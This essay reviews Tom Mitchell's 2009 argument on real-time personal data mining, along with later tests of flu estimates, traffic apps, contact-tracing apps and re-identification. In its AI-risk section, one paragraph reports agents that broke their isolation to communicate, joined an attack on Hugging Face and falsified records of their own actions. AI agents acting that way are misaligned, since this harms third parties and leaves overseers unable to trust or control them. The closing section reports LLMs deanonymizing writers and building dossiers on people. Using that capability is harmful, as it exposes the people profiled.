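# Tom Mitchell's "Mining Our Reality" (2009): the benefits and privacy risks of mining personal data

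## What Mitchell argued in 2009 and how he restated it later

"Mining Our Reality" is a two-page essay on the benefits and dangers of analysing personal data in real time. *Science* published it on 18 December 2009 as a Perspective, the journal's format for short commentary. Its author, Tom Mitchell, headed the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University and was a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

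Mitchell wrote about using computers to analyse, in real time, what people do, say and search for, and where they go. He expected benefits for health, traffic and social science but saw risks to privacy, and he proposed technical protections and a public debate about the rules. This account is based on the abstract and reference list, the university's news release, which includes quotations from the essay, and a radio interview Mitchell gave the day it appeared.

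### From card payments to phones

Data mining uses algorithms to find patterns in large collections of records. Companies had long applied it to historical records such as card transactions, which a bank can search for the spending pattern that tends to follow the theft of a card. Mitchell reported a shift from mining such archives to mining people's movements, conversations and searches as they happen. Researchers call this reality mining, which means applying data mining to traces of daily life such as phone locations, calls and sensor readings.

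Mobile phones supply most of the traces. A phone in use contacts the nearest mast, which reveals its rough position, and the phone company records the length of each call and the number dialled. Pentland, Lazer and colleagues described earlier research using such data in *Improving Public Health and Medicine by use of Reality Mining*, a survey for an American health foundation from about the time of the essay. In the 2004–05 academic year, MIT students carried one hundred phones that used Bluetooth to detect who else was nearby. From the patterns of who was near whom and when, researchers could map each participant's friends and co-workers with an average accuracy of 96%. Another project analysed 12 billion phone calls in Britain, with the numbers scrambled, and found that regions with more diverse patterns of communication tended to be less deprived (the correlation with the index of deprivation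 was −0.75).

One hundred phones at one university are weak evidence for a general accuracy figure, and a correlation across regions doesn't show which factor causes the other. But the student experiment shows why the same data can bring both benefits and risks. The map that interests a sociologist also identifies each student's friends, and a phone company could try to make a similar map of customers who never volunteered for a study.

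Real-time data add speed. In the NPR radio interview *Data Mining in the Mobile World* (2009), where he appeared with the computer scientist Deborah Estrin, Mitchell named two uses that were already running. One was traffic monitoring from the GPS positions of phones, which he thought could have a huge effect on congestion and pollution. The other, one of his favourites, was Google Flu Trends, which estimated how common flu was from searches that seemed to go with flu-like symptoms, such as a search for the nearest pharmacy. Mitchell considered the estimate a pretty good reflection of the figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Pentland and colleagues noted that the CDC's own estimates ran one to two weeks behind events, while Google's ran a day or less behind. They also noted that news of an outbreak somewhere else could prompt people to search when nobody near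 them was ill.

Mitchell drew on other people's results more than he presented his own. He cites work on computational social science, which studies society through digital traces, as well as on detecting flu from searches and on privacy-preserving data mining, which finds patterns without exposing the underlying records. Computational social science was then very new. David Lazer, a Harvard professor of public policy and an advocate of the field, told PBS in *Researchers Mine Cell Phone Data for Insight Into Human Behavior* (2009) that he hoped phone data could give some picture of the structure of society, and that researchers had so far seen "some beginning hints of it".

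A private meeting in California in February 2009 led Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher, to write about privacy. The meeting, documented in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, was about how advances in AI might affect society. The participants mostly discounted the idea of a runaway superintelligence. They worried more about criminals, and asked, among other things, what would happen if somebody used AI to mine personal information from smartphones. Mitchell told The New York Times for *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that he went in very optimistic about AI and came out wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about "the vast amounts of data collected about our personal lives". "Mining Our Reality" appeared five months after that article.

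### The four claims

The essay makes four claims that later evidence can bear on:

1. Mining data of this kind can reduce congestion, pollution and disease, and can improve public services.
2. Aggregating the data creates risks to privacy on a scale that people have never faced before. (Aggregation means bringing data about the same people from several sources together in one place.)
3. Technical means can limit those risks.
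4. The rules on collection, ownership and privacy remain unresolved, and until people resolve them they are likely to be the factor that limits the benefits.

The claim about benefits is modest, since a single working traffic map would make it true. The size of the gains matters more, as does whether they last once a system is used outside the laboratory.

The claim about aggregation is stronger, but in one respect too narrow. Ira Flatow, who hosted the radio programme, opened it by pointing out that a phone's GPS shows where the phone is every night, which is probably where its owner lives. Adding medical records or search histories reveals far more, but a company with only location data can already learn a good deal that its customers never told it.

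The last claim is a forecast, and the easiest of the four to get wrong. It holds only if the data are good enough and the methods work, so that disagreement about the rules is the obstacle. Benefits could also fail to appear because the estimates are inaccurate or too few people take part. Unresolved rules may also hold back hospitals and cities, which must answer to patients and voters, much more than companies that collect data first and wait for someone to object. If so, the missing rules would limit the public benefits that Mitchell cared about and do little to limit the risks.

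### A warning by phone and a pool of hospital results

Mitchell gave two examples. In one, a phone company and a medical centre combine their data to warn people who were recently near a newly diagnosed patient. The medical centre has the diagnosis, and the phone company has location records for the patient's phone and those of all its other customers. They need both sets of data to look up where the patient has been over the past few days, find other phones that were in the same places at the same times, and call their owners.

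The same steps also create privacy risks. In the simplest version of the scheme, the phone company learns who is ill, and the medical centre may learn who spent time with whom. Someone who gets the warning and met only two or three people that week can guess who the patient is.

In the other case, several hospitals want to learn from their combined patient records. Each hospital analyses its own records and shares only encrypted results, which the group then pools, so no one has to gather the patients' files in one place. This example of privacy-preserving data mining is the essay's main support for the claim that technical means can limit the risks.

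Privacy is easier to protect in the hospital example because the hospitals need only a statistic, which doesn't have to identify anyone. The phone warning has to reach particular people because of what happened to another person, so any method must transmit some information about individuals. A protection that works well for the hospitals therefore won't necessarily work for the warning service, which is the more striking of the two examples and the one Mitchell returned to later.

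### What stands in the way of sharing

Mitchell returned to these themes in at least two conversations around 2014. One was with Microsoft, whose summary of the recording, *Chat with Tom Mitchell*, is undated, but in it he describes a program his group started in January 2010 as about four years old. By then his thinking centred on phones. He said that a mobile phone can collect more data about its owner than any other thing on earth.

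The interviewer asked about government agencies that mine people's data and can switch on webcams without the owner noticing. Mitchell separated the question of whether an agency should collect a given type of data from the question of whether it should let society make that decision. The distinction is useful because people who disagree on the first question can agree on the second. Someone who thinks a surveillance programme is justified may still object that nobody outside the agency had the chance to refuse it. The distinction also clarifies the public debate he had called for in 2009, since the public can't debate the rules without knowing what the agencies are doing.

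Asked what governments should change, Mitchell answered, "Data will become wealth". He expected a large part of future wealth creation to depend on who collects, owns and has access to data. He did not propose a policy, but said that society needed awareness and discussion at this point, which was roughly the essay's conclusion too.

Mitchell gave a more detailed argument to GiveWell, an American organisation that researches where charitable money does the most good. *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014) summarises what he said in GiveWell's words. It includes the phone warning again, but in this version a week of stored locations is searched to find everyone who had been in extended contact with a patient who has a particularly contagious disease. According to the notes, many such uses are technologically feasible, but nobody pursues them because of privacy concerns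 and data ownership.

Mitchell argued that most people treat information as either private or not private and overlook the degrees in between. (For example, a city takes much more privacy from people by storing each phone's route than by counting the phones that cross a bridge each hour.) He thought that people therefore underestimate the benefits of giving up a modest amount of privacy, and that most of them, including policymakers, do not realise how far privacy-preserving data mining can improve the trade-off. He wanted more research on such methods, but he left it to policymakers and the public to decide how much privacy to give up.

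This is a reasonable account of how a careful person might think about the trade, but it leans towards sharing. It leaves out the possibility that people insist on full privacy because they don't trust whoever asks for a modest reduction to stop there. Someone can understand that privacy comes in degrees and still expect a count of phones to become a record of people's routes within a few years.

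The part on ownership goes beyond what is known of the essay, which listed ownership among the unresolved rules. According to GiveWell's summary, companies usually share data only if they expect to profit, and socially valuable uses often bring no profit. Regulation blocks other uses, and the summary's example is HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, described as preventing medical providers from sharing data. That description is too strong, because HIPAA allows sharing for treatment and public health reporting, among other purposes. The point about incentives is more convincing. It implies that even if a perfect privacy technology were adopted everywhere, firms would still have no reason to release much of the useful data they hold.

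By 2017 this had become the main theme. Mitchell and the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson had just chaired a study of technology and jobs for the US National Academies, and they wrote a commentary for *Nature* that Scientific American published on 13 April as *We Must Track How Technology Is Changing Work*. They argued that policymakers could not tell which technologies were replacing or changing which jobs. Yet much of the evidence existed. Job sites held millions of postings with the skills each one required, universities knew which students would graduate with which skills, and platform companies knew how many freelancers they used, for how many hours and where. Organisations shared hardly any of it. The first reason Mitchell and Brynjolfsson gave was that companies feared helping their competitors, followed by privacy, cultural inertia and regulations against sharing.

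In one of their examples, a job-placement website may be able to see in its own records which retraining programmes get laid-off workers into new jobs. The company would lose nothing by publishing the figures, and they would help the next group of laid-off workers, but it has little incentive to do so. The two authors wanted an integrated national strategy to combine public and private data, which would reward companies in new ways for contributing and sometimes compel them by law. The labour-market firms they had talked to, including LinkedIn and Manpower, said they were open to sharing, though saying so did not commit them to it.

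Their safeguard differs from the one in the hospital case. A "trusted broker", similar to a census bureau, would receive data or statistical summaries from many organisations, protect the rights of those who supplied them, and publish summaries for everyone. They noted that technologies for sharing statistics while protecting privacy were becoming more available. But people would have to trust the broker as an institution, whereas pooling encrypted results was appealing because the hospitals needed to trust each other less. If the broker holds the underlying records, it is also an aggregator, with the risk Mitchell described in 2009.

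In the commentary, Mitchell and Brynjolfsson also acknowledged that digital traces don't represent everyone. Truck drivers, for example, are not as well represented on LinkedIn as Java programmers, and not everybody owns a smartphone. They therefore wanted to check private data against government surveys and flag any remaining bias. A skewed sample limits the benefits Mitchell forecast in the essay, however well the rules are written. He remained enthusiastic about real-time data. In Spice's university news article, *Policymakers "Flying Blind" Into Future of Work*, he said governments should learn from industry how to use it. He and Brynjolfsson also urged governments to monitor the effects of each new policy and adjust it as results came in.

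### Privacy compared with the risks of AI

GiveWell spoke to Mitchell for an investigation of AI and asked him about the threat that extremely intelligent systems might pose to society. He considered it a lesser concern than computer viruses or the trade-offs over privacy and data sharing. According to the notes, he thought advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years.

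The argument rests on incentives. A virus on a phone can record the owner, track their movements, make payments, or send emails in their name while blocking the calls that would expose the fraud. Criminals profit from this, so some people will probably write more damaging viruses as they become possible, and progress in machine learning may make the viruses cleverer. But few researchers have any reason to develop an AI that threatens society.

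Mitchell allowed for one exception, an accident in the very long run. The Never-Ending Language Learner, the 2010 program he had described to Microsoft, only read the web to gather facts. Researchers were interested in letting such systems act, for instance by hosting web pages or sending emails. People could still mostly understand what the systems learned and why they made their decisions. If later systems became harder to understand, and one for some reason had a motive to obscure its behaviour, it might cause harm that nobody had anticipated.

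In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) established in an investigation for the evaluation group METR. Some of the agents also worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions. The forecast therefore failed after twelve years, and it failed by the accidental route.

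In 2014 Mitchell's view was an ordinary one among AI researchers. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the panel behind the Asilomar meeting, recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that participants had generally favoured careful study and felt no great urgency to act. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of researchers in the field had changed their minds, chiefly because machine perception was starting to work. Mitchell's doubts were partly about the question itself. He told Microsoft that it is misguided to ask when computers will become more intelligent than people, because the question treats intelligence as one quantity. He preferred to speak of a "multilarity", in which computers overtake people at one ability after another. That description seems right, but it doesn't settle how dangerous a system becomes once it is ahead in the abilities needed for, say, breaking into other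 computers.

Mitchell later engaged more with AI risk but gave no new estimate of it. He signed the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter that asked for research to ensure that AI systems do what people want them to do. The letter gave no timetable and did not rank the risks. On his Carnegie Mellon University web page, he has opposed proposals to ban AI development, supported efforts to anticipate its effects, and argued for regulating AI mainly by application, with quite different rules for medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. That approach suits AI products better than personal data, because the rules on collection and ownership that he asked for in 2009 have to apply before anyone knows how the data will be used.

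A podcast interview in May 2025, *[Bonus Interview] Tom Mitchell on AI's Past, Present, and Future* (2025), also covered privacy and mathematical techniques for protecting it, among other subjects. Mitchell has since started a podcast on the history of his field. In *Machine Learning*, he asked Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google and began to warn about AI, what people working in the area should do in response to the risk. Hinton answered at length, and Mitchell moved on without giving his own view. The biographical note to Smith's *Demystifying Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (2026), an interview from February of that year, describes him as still optimistic about the future of machine learning and AI. He neither repeats nor retracts the figure of 20 to 40 years in any of these sources.

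## Measurements of systems that were built

Researchers have since tested three of the uses Mitchell hoped for: flu estimates from searches, traffic information from phones, and warnings to people who had been near a patient. Flu estimates are the easiest to test because official figures arrive soon afterwards. Warnings are much harder to test because researchers can't observe the infections that were prevented.

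### Flu from searches

*Detecting Influenza Epidemics Using Search Engine Query Data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how Google Flu Trends worked. A team from Google and the CDC counted how often people typed each of the 50 million most common search queries in the United States every week from 2003 to 2008. They tested each query separately to see how closely its share of all searches followed the CDC's figures for the share of doctor visits that involved flu-like illness. They then ranked the queries by fit and combined the top 45, because adding more made the estimates worse.

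The final model had one input:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, Q is the combined share of searches for the 45 queries, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which lets a straight line fit quantities that must stay between 0 and 1. In weeks the team kept out of the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine regions.

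The model's weakness was the choice of queries. With 50 million candidates and only 1,152 data points, some queries will match the flu season by chance, or because they are popular in winter for other reasons. The model badly underestimated the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, which came outside the usual season, and Google revised it. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer, who had spoken hopefully about phone data in 2009, and three co-authors found that the revised model's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point were more than double the CDC's figure.

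Lazer and his co-authors gave two main reasons. Google's engineers had treated having a lot of data as a substitute for careful measurement, and the company kept changing its search engine. For example, when Google began suggesting related searches, people made more flu-related searches without being any more likely to have flu. Google Flu Trends' average error was more than 50% larger than that of a simple projection from the CDC's own figures, even though those figures were weeks old. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

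When Lazer and his co-authors combined Google search data with the older CDC figures, the average error fell by about a quarter compared with the CDC figures alone. In *Accurate Estimation of Influenza Epidemics Using Google Search Data via ARGO*, Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) refitted their model every week to the most recent two years of data so that it could adapt as people's searches changed. It outperformed both Google's estimates and a model that used only past official figures. Search data therefore work better as a supplement to official surveillance than as a replacement for it. These tests measure only accuracy and don't establish that a hospital or health department used the earlier estimates to prevent any illness.

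### Traffic from phones

In *Quantifying the Sustainability Impact of Google Maps* (2021), Arora and colleagues at Google estimated the app's benefits by simulating traffic in Salt Lake City and comparing the routes it recommended with the routes drivers would otherwise have taken. On average, users saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. Among drivers whom the app sent a different way, the savings were 19.3% and 3.4%.

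These gains are useful but far smaller than the effect on congestion and pollution that Mitchell imagined. They also come from a simulation of one city by the company that makes the product. The averages describe people who use the app. They do not show how the app affects residents of a quiet street when it sends drivers down it, or whether easier journeys encourage people to drive more.

### How a phone detects a contact

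Contact-warning apps are the closest match to Mitchell's example of a phone company and a medical centre that pool their data. More than 100 countries deployed such apps during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Malekinejad, Mendez-Lizarraga and colleagues (2026) in *Transforming a Pandemic Tool Into a Public Health Asset*. Most of the apps used exposure notification, a system from Google and Apple that warns phone owners that they were recently near someone who has since tested positive, without pooling the data.

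Finland's app, as described by Kitowska, Pihlajamäki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Finnish Exposure Notification App "Koronavilkku"*, worked in five steps:

1. Phones that come near each other exchange random keys over Bluetooth, and each phone stores the keys it receives.
2. When a user tests positive, the health service issues a one-time code, which prevents people from reporting infections they don't have.
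3. If the user enters the code, the phone sends its own keys to a server.
4. Every other phone regularly downloads the keys of infected users and compares them with the ones it has stored.
5. If a phone finds a match, it calculates a risk value for the contact, and it shows a warning if the risk is high enough.

Bluetooth signal strength gives a rough idea of distance. In Canada, for instance, a contact counted if two phones were within two metres of each other for at least 15 minutes.

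In exposure notification, the server has a list of random keys from infected people's phones, but no record of who met whom or where. The phone company learns nothing about anyone's health. People can still guess who the patient is, but the system doesn't collect movements and diagnoses centrally.

The main drawback of exposure notification is its coverage, because it works only when both people use the app. If 45% of a population uses it, and users mix with everyone else at random, both people have it in only about 20% of contacts (0.45 × 0.45). Mitchell's scheme could have reached any of the phone company's customers, even those who had never heard of it. But GPS would have been a poor way to find those contacts. Malekinejad and colleagues note that standard GPS can't reliably determine a person's exact position and drains the battery.

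### A million cases averted in England and Wales?

The NHS COVID-19 app, which used the Google and Apple system, started in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, analysed its first year. Some of the team worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which was responsible for the app. Users reported about 2.14 million positive tests, and the app sent 7.0 million warnings, or 3.28 for each reported case. Use peaked in June 2021, when 13.9 million phones had contact tracing switched on, equivalent to 29% of people aged 16 or over.

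The warnings reached people at higher risk. The odds that a recently warned user would report a positive test were usually more than three times those of other users. The ratio ranged from 2.4 to 77 in May 2021, when few people had the virus. Some of the difference may reflect extra testing, because from spring 2021 the app advised warned users to book a test.

To estimate how many infections the warnings prevented, Kendall and colleagues multiplied five quantities for each day:

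cases averted = N × p × f × r × c

- N is the number of warnings.
- p is the proportion of warned people who were infected.
- f is the fraction of their infectious period between the warning and the moment they learned of the infection in some other way.
- r is the proportion by which they reduced risky contacts because of the warning.
- c is the number of cases in the chain of infections that each of them would otherwise have started.

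The result was about 1 million cases averted (range 450,000 to 1.4 million), along with 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths (range 4,600 to 13,000).

Only N is close to a direct count. Kendall and colleagues estimated p from the positive tests that warned users entered, which probably makes it too low, since some infected people never took a test or never reported one. They had little data on r, so they assumed that people cut their risky contacts by 60% until the Delta variant arrived in May 2021 and by 40% after that. The range around the million comes from plausible higher and lower values for these reductions, so the true figure could lie outside it if the other quantities are wrong.

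People in areas where many installed the app may also have been more careful in other ways, in which case infections would have been lower there even if the app did nothing. A change to the app on 29 October 2020 provides better evidence that the app itself reduced infections. The new version lowered the risk level at which phones gave a warning. Citing an earlier analysis by Wymant and colleagues, Kendall and colleagues report that warnings per case rose 2.9-fold and the estimated effect rose 2.4- to 2.8-fold. The update wouldn't have suddenly made careful people more careful, so differences in caution between areas can't easily explain the jump.

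The change is weaker evidence than a planned experiment would have been. Wymant and colleagues estimated that the app reduced cases in its first three months by 13% using a model, and by 24% using a statistical comparison of areas. The model multiplies by the number of warnings, so more warnings always produce a larger estimate, and only the comparison of areas can test whether they had a larger effect. England also entered a national lockdown a week after the update, which makes the periods before and after harder to compare. Even so, it's difficult to see why the effect would have risen almost in proportion to the number of warnings if they had made no difference.

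### Finland and Canada

At its peak in spring 2021, 53% of people over 16 in Finland, or 45% of the whole population, were using the country's exposure notification app. Uptake this high should have made the app a good test of exposure notification, but Kitowska and colleagues could not estimate how many infections it prevented. Finnish law and the European design emphasized privacy so strongly that the app gathered very little information about its own performance, so the researchers relied on server counts and a survey of 4,061 people in April 2022.

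The evaluation revealed a serious problem with the one-time codes. Users entered 64,642 of the 94,280 codes that the health service issued, or 69%. (The study's abstract presents the same numbers as infected users who did not get a code, but the main text makes clear that they are codes entered.) But in the survey, close to 70% of the app users who had tested positive said they had never received a code. Health workers issued the codes by hand at first and couldn't keep up when infections rose. Some regions automated the process from June 2021, but elsewhere it remained slow, partly because the necessary computer systems weren't connected.

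Finland's experience with its app is relevant to Mitchell's forecast that unresolved rules would be the limiting factor. Many Finns had installed the app, and most were willing to report an infection when they could. An ordinary administrative delay, rather than anyone's view of privacy, stopped many warnings. Better links between laboratories and the app would have helped without requiring anyone's location. Among people who stopped using the app, the most common reasons were that they saw no use for it in controlling the pandemic (34%) or for themselves (32%), followed by its effect on the battery (26%).

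Uptake was much lower in Canada, where about 8% of the population were active users in March 2021. Sun, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*, estimated that the app averted between 6,284 and 10,894 infections in six provinces from March to July 2021, equal to 1.6–2.9% of the cases recorded there. They used the same kind of model as the British researchers. Because of the app's privacy protections, they could not estimate three of the five quantities from Canadian data, so they took plausible values from other studies, including the British one. The Canadian result therefore can't independently confirm the British estimates.

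In Newfoundland and Labrador, the estimate of cases averted depends heavily on the length of the chains of infection. Nearly 23% of people there used the app, and Sun and colleagues estimated that it averted 172 to 298 cases, while the province recorded only 439. But the app sent just 564 warnings. On the study's lower assumptions, 5% of the people warned were infected, which is about 28 people. About half of the infections they would pass on were still preventable, and quarantine stopped 45% of those. This has the same effect as isolating about six infected people completely. To reach 172 cases averted, each of the six would have had to start a chain of about 27 infections. That could happen in a growing outbreak, but the province would probably have tightened its restrictions long before the chains reached that length.

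### How reviewers rate the evidence

Two recent reviews are more cautious about contact tracing than the studies of individual apps. Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues (2025) examined 97 studies of measures such as masks, lockdowns and contact tracing in *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*. They rated the certainty of the evidence on the NHS app as "very low". They based this rating on two modelling studies, one of an app in Glasgow and one of how many days back the warnings should go, and did not take account of the analysis by Kendall and colleagues. They judged the evidence inconclusive for contact tracing in general, including tracing by telephone.

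Nunns, Febrey and colleagues (2026) excluded modelling studies from *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases*, which left five main studies of COVID-19. They also found these inconclusive. Two of the five examined the same technical fault, which caused the UK tracing system to miss about 16,000 positive cases and delayed the warnings to their contacts. One study found that the fault led to more infections and deaths. The other found no difference in the number of cases among contacts, although patients' direct contacts were slightly more likely to go to hospital.

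A randomised trial in Cameroon tested a system that pooled data more centrally. People registered in an app, a tracing unit received the details of anyone who tested positive, and after an interview the system automatically texted that person's contacts. Nunns and colleagues rated the trial as strong and report that it found no improvement in case detection over manual tracing. This is some evidence that a central unit with names and test results won't necessarily do better, though one trial in one country can't settle the question.

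These ratings describe the quality of the evidence, and an app can work well even if nobody has tested it properly. Neither review includes a randomised trial of the Bluetooth design. The NHS app probably prevented many infections, given the accuracy of its warnings and what happened when it sent more of them, but the figure of 1 million is much less certain.

### Would more data have made better apps?

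In *COVID-19 Apps Are Terrible—They Didn't Have to Be* (2020), the law professors Jane Bambauer and Brian Ray argued that American apps were ineffective because their main purpose was to protect privacy. A user learned of a contact only if the other person had installed the same app, tested positive and chosen to report it. Even then the warning was crude, because Bluetooth can't distinguish a conversation indoors from one outdoors, or detect that somebody was wearing a mask or had left the phone in another room. Google and Apple did not allow health authorities to improve the warnings by adding location data, even for users who wanted to share it.

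Bambauer and Ray proposed combining Bluetooth with GPS and storing the data centrally, under strict rules on who could use them, for what purpose and for how long. Health officials could then warn a patient's contacts and the people those contacts had met. The government could encourage people to join with cash or phone vouchers. Bambauer and Ray pointed to South Korea, which used location records, card payments and cameras to trace contacts and had about 500 cases per million people at the time, compared with more than 30,000 in the United States. They still considered the Korean system too intrusive. Officials had published patients' location histories without names, and people identified some of the patients.

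The Korean comparison is weak evidence for their design, because the two countries also differed in testing, quarantine and many other ways. They judged privacy-first apps in November 2020, before researchers had published results for the NHS app. That app followed the same Google and Apple rules, so if it prevented even the lower estimate of 450,000 cases, the design was quite useful. Low uptake and slow reporting may explain more of the American failure than the lack of GPS data.

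The opposing argument is that collecting more data would have invited misuse and undermined the trust the apps needed. In Brookings' *The dangers of tech-driven solutions to COVID-19*, the law professors Julie Cohen, Woodrow Hartzog and Laura Moy gave the example of Care19, an app for North and South Dakota that passed user information to Google and the location company Foursquare, contrary to its privacy policy. The developer had built the app from standard software components, which sent out advertising identifiers by design. A central store would have contained far more sensitive information, and people who already had reason to fear the police or immigration officers might not have used the apps.

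However, Cohen, Hartzog and Moy criticized the Google and Apple design for reducing privacy to individual control over data. They thought public health surveillance needs to cover everyone and therefore needs public trust. They wanted laws to keep health data separate from other uses and require its destruction after the emergency. Bambauer and Ray wanted much the same protections, and the two groups disagreed mostly about whether a government could have made people believe such a promise during a pandemic. In the survey by Malekinejad and colleagues, 15 of 20 experts named public mistrust of government as a major barrier to the apps. The sample was small and most of the experts had worked on such systems, but their answer suggests that a central store of data would have had trouble attracting users in countries where trust was already low. A central store might have done better in Finland,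 where most survey respondents said they would have accepted more data collection.

Bambauer and Ray have a stronger case on evaluation, since a health service can't improve an app if it doesn't know how well the app works. But an app can match contacts on the phone and still collect statistics. The NHS app sent anonymous daily reports to a central server, with approval from Google, Apple and the UK's data protection regulator. Kendall and colleagues used the totals for their estimates. An update to Canada's app in February 2021, about seven months after the app's first trial in Ontario, added many of the statistics that Sun and colleagues needed.

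## Experiments and proofs on privacy

The simplest technical protection is to remove people's names before sharing their records, but researchers have tested this many times since 2009, and it often fails. The methods Mitchell proposed are stronger because mathematicians can prove what the methods hide, but the proofs cover less than users might hope.

### Four places and times

Exposure notification keeps people's movements off central servers, but phone companies still store them. A company that shares these records for research can replace each customer's name and number with a random code. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013) examined 15 months of records for 1.5 million people to find out how much anonymity such codes leave. The data came from a small European country in 2006–07, according to The Journalist's Resource's summary of the study, *Unique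 in the crowd*.

Each record gave the hour and the nearest phone mast. The researchers took a few random points from one person's record and checked whether anyone else had been at the same places at the same times. In 95% of cases, four points matched only that person. Making the data coarser gave surprisingly little protection. Uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so data ten times as coarse would single out only about a fifth fewer people.

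The share of people who can be singled out depends on how much they use their phones. In Shenzhen, China, where many customers made few calls, four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and extra points raised this only to about 80%, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*.

Some researchers objected that a dataset covering a whole country would include many people with similar lives. One estimate was that four points would single out only about 1% of 20 million people. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested the method behind that estimate on three months of records for 1 million people. Using a sample of 200,000, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but they actually singled out about 70%.

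Their own statistical model estimates that four points single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. They also proved a lower limit. Uniqueness falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line that continues the latest drop must end up below the true figure. The true figure is therefore at least 22% for four points and at least 87% for five. The proof assumes that people move independently of each other, which isn't quite true of couples or school classes. Even 22% is far above the 5% risk that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

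A unique record still has no name on it. To attach one, an outsider has to know a few places where a particular person was, and when, which a colleague might know or the person might have posted online. The 95% is therefore the share of people whom a well-informed outsider could find. Nobody in the study tried to find them, but *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* lists several cases where people did try with other data. These include film ratings released by Netflix, which researchers matched to public reviews, and New York taxi records with poorly disguised cab numbers. Anyone with a paparazzi photograph of a celebrity getting into a cab could look up the trip.

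### Matching two sets of records

Mitchell warned about aggregation, and a study from MIT tested his warning. *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (Kondor, Hashemian and colleagues, 2017) used two datasets without names, both from the same week in Singapore in 2011. One covered the calls and texts of 2.84 million phone users, and the other covered bus and train journeys on 3.35 million smart cards.

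The program looked for a phone and a card that repeatedly appeared close together in time and place. If a phone made a call on one side of the city while a card tapped in on the other, they almost certainly belonged to different people, and the program counted this as an alibi. For each card, it then chose the phone with the most matches and no alibi.

Kondor and colleagues had no list of true owners to check the matches against, so they estimated how often a card's real owner would match it better than all the other phone users would by chance. For typical passengers, who made three or four trips a day, the estimate was 16.8% after one week and, by extrapolation, 55% after four. The figures for all users were much lower, about 8% and 26%, because many people rarely travelled or called. The estimate rose to over 95% after one week if both datasets recorded a location about once an hour, as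 phone apps easily can.

The data can't confirm the assumption behind these figures, that a person's own calls and journeys coincide in time about as often as those of two strangers. Matching would be easier for people who call home whenever they get off the train and harder for people who never use their phones while travelling. Kondor and colleagues considered their results a lower limit because a better method could give more weight to a match at a remote bus stop than to one at a crowded station.

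The Benton Institute's *The privacy risks of compiling mobility data* points out that if one dataset has names, matching it with an anonymous dataset can identify the people in both. A match between two nameless records only produces a longer nameless record. But a phone company knows who its customers are, so it could learn a great deal about them from a transport agency's "anonymous" journey records. This supports Mitchell's claim that combining data creates risks that neither dataset creates alone.

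### Language models and anonymous text

A simple program can compare location records because they have a regular form. Text lacks that form, so unmasking an anonymous account used to take hours of reading and searching. Language models have greatly reduced this work.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each user to a model that could search the web. The model named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

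Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles were easier to identify than most, because people who link an account to their real name have little to hide. A harder test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some details. The model named 9 of 33 scientists, apparently correctly, although the researchers could not be certain. In another test, the researchers tried to link two halves of the same person's Reddit comments about films. People who wrote more were much easier to link. When 90% of the proposed links had to be right, the method found 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

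A model may not need to search the web to identify an anonymous writer. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, without web access or a list of candidates, named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model can't have memorised them. A Chinese news report on the study, *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026), says that 3,342 people wrote the reviews and that the weakest of the five models tested named the author of only 5.4%. The method works on people who have published a lot online, as many researchers have. Claude Fable 5.2 still failed on the other 45% of the reviews, and an employer or an angry author who trusted a wrong answer could punish the wrong person.

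Other experiments tested what models can learn about a person whose name they are given. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents and professional investigators answer intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, using only public sources. The agents did as well as the investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. In a separate test, the agents wrote a full dossier on each volunteer. One participant wrote that a dossier had revealed "infidelity I thought was well hidden". By the volunteers' median estimate, a person would have needed 30 hours to do the same work.

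The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) that the agents profiled about 140 people for about $100 each. The 89 people who read their whole dossier rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought it could seriously harm them or someone close to them. Volunteers may have more or less to find than the average person, so the 27% is only a rough guide for everyone else. The cost is more informative because a jealous former partner could afford it.

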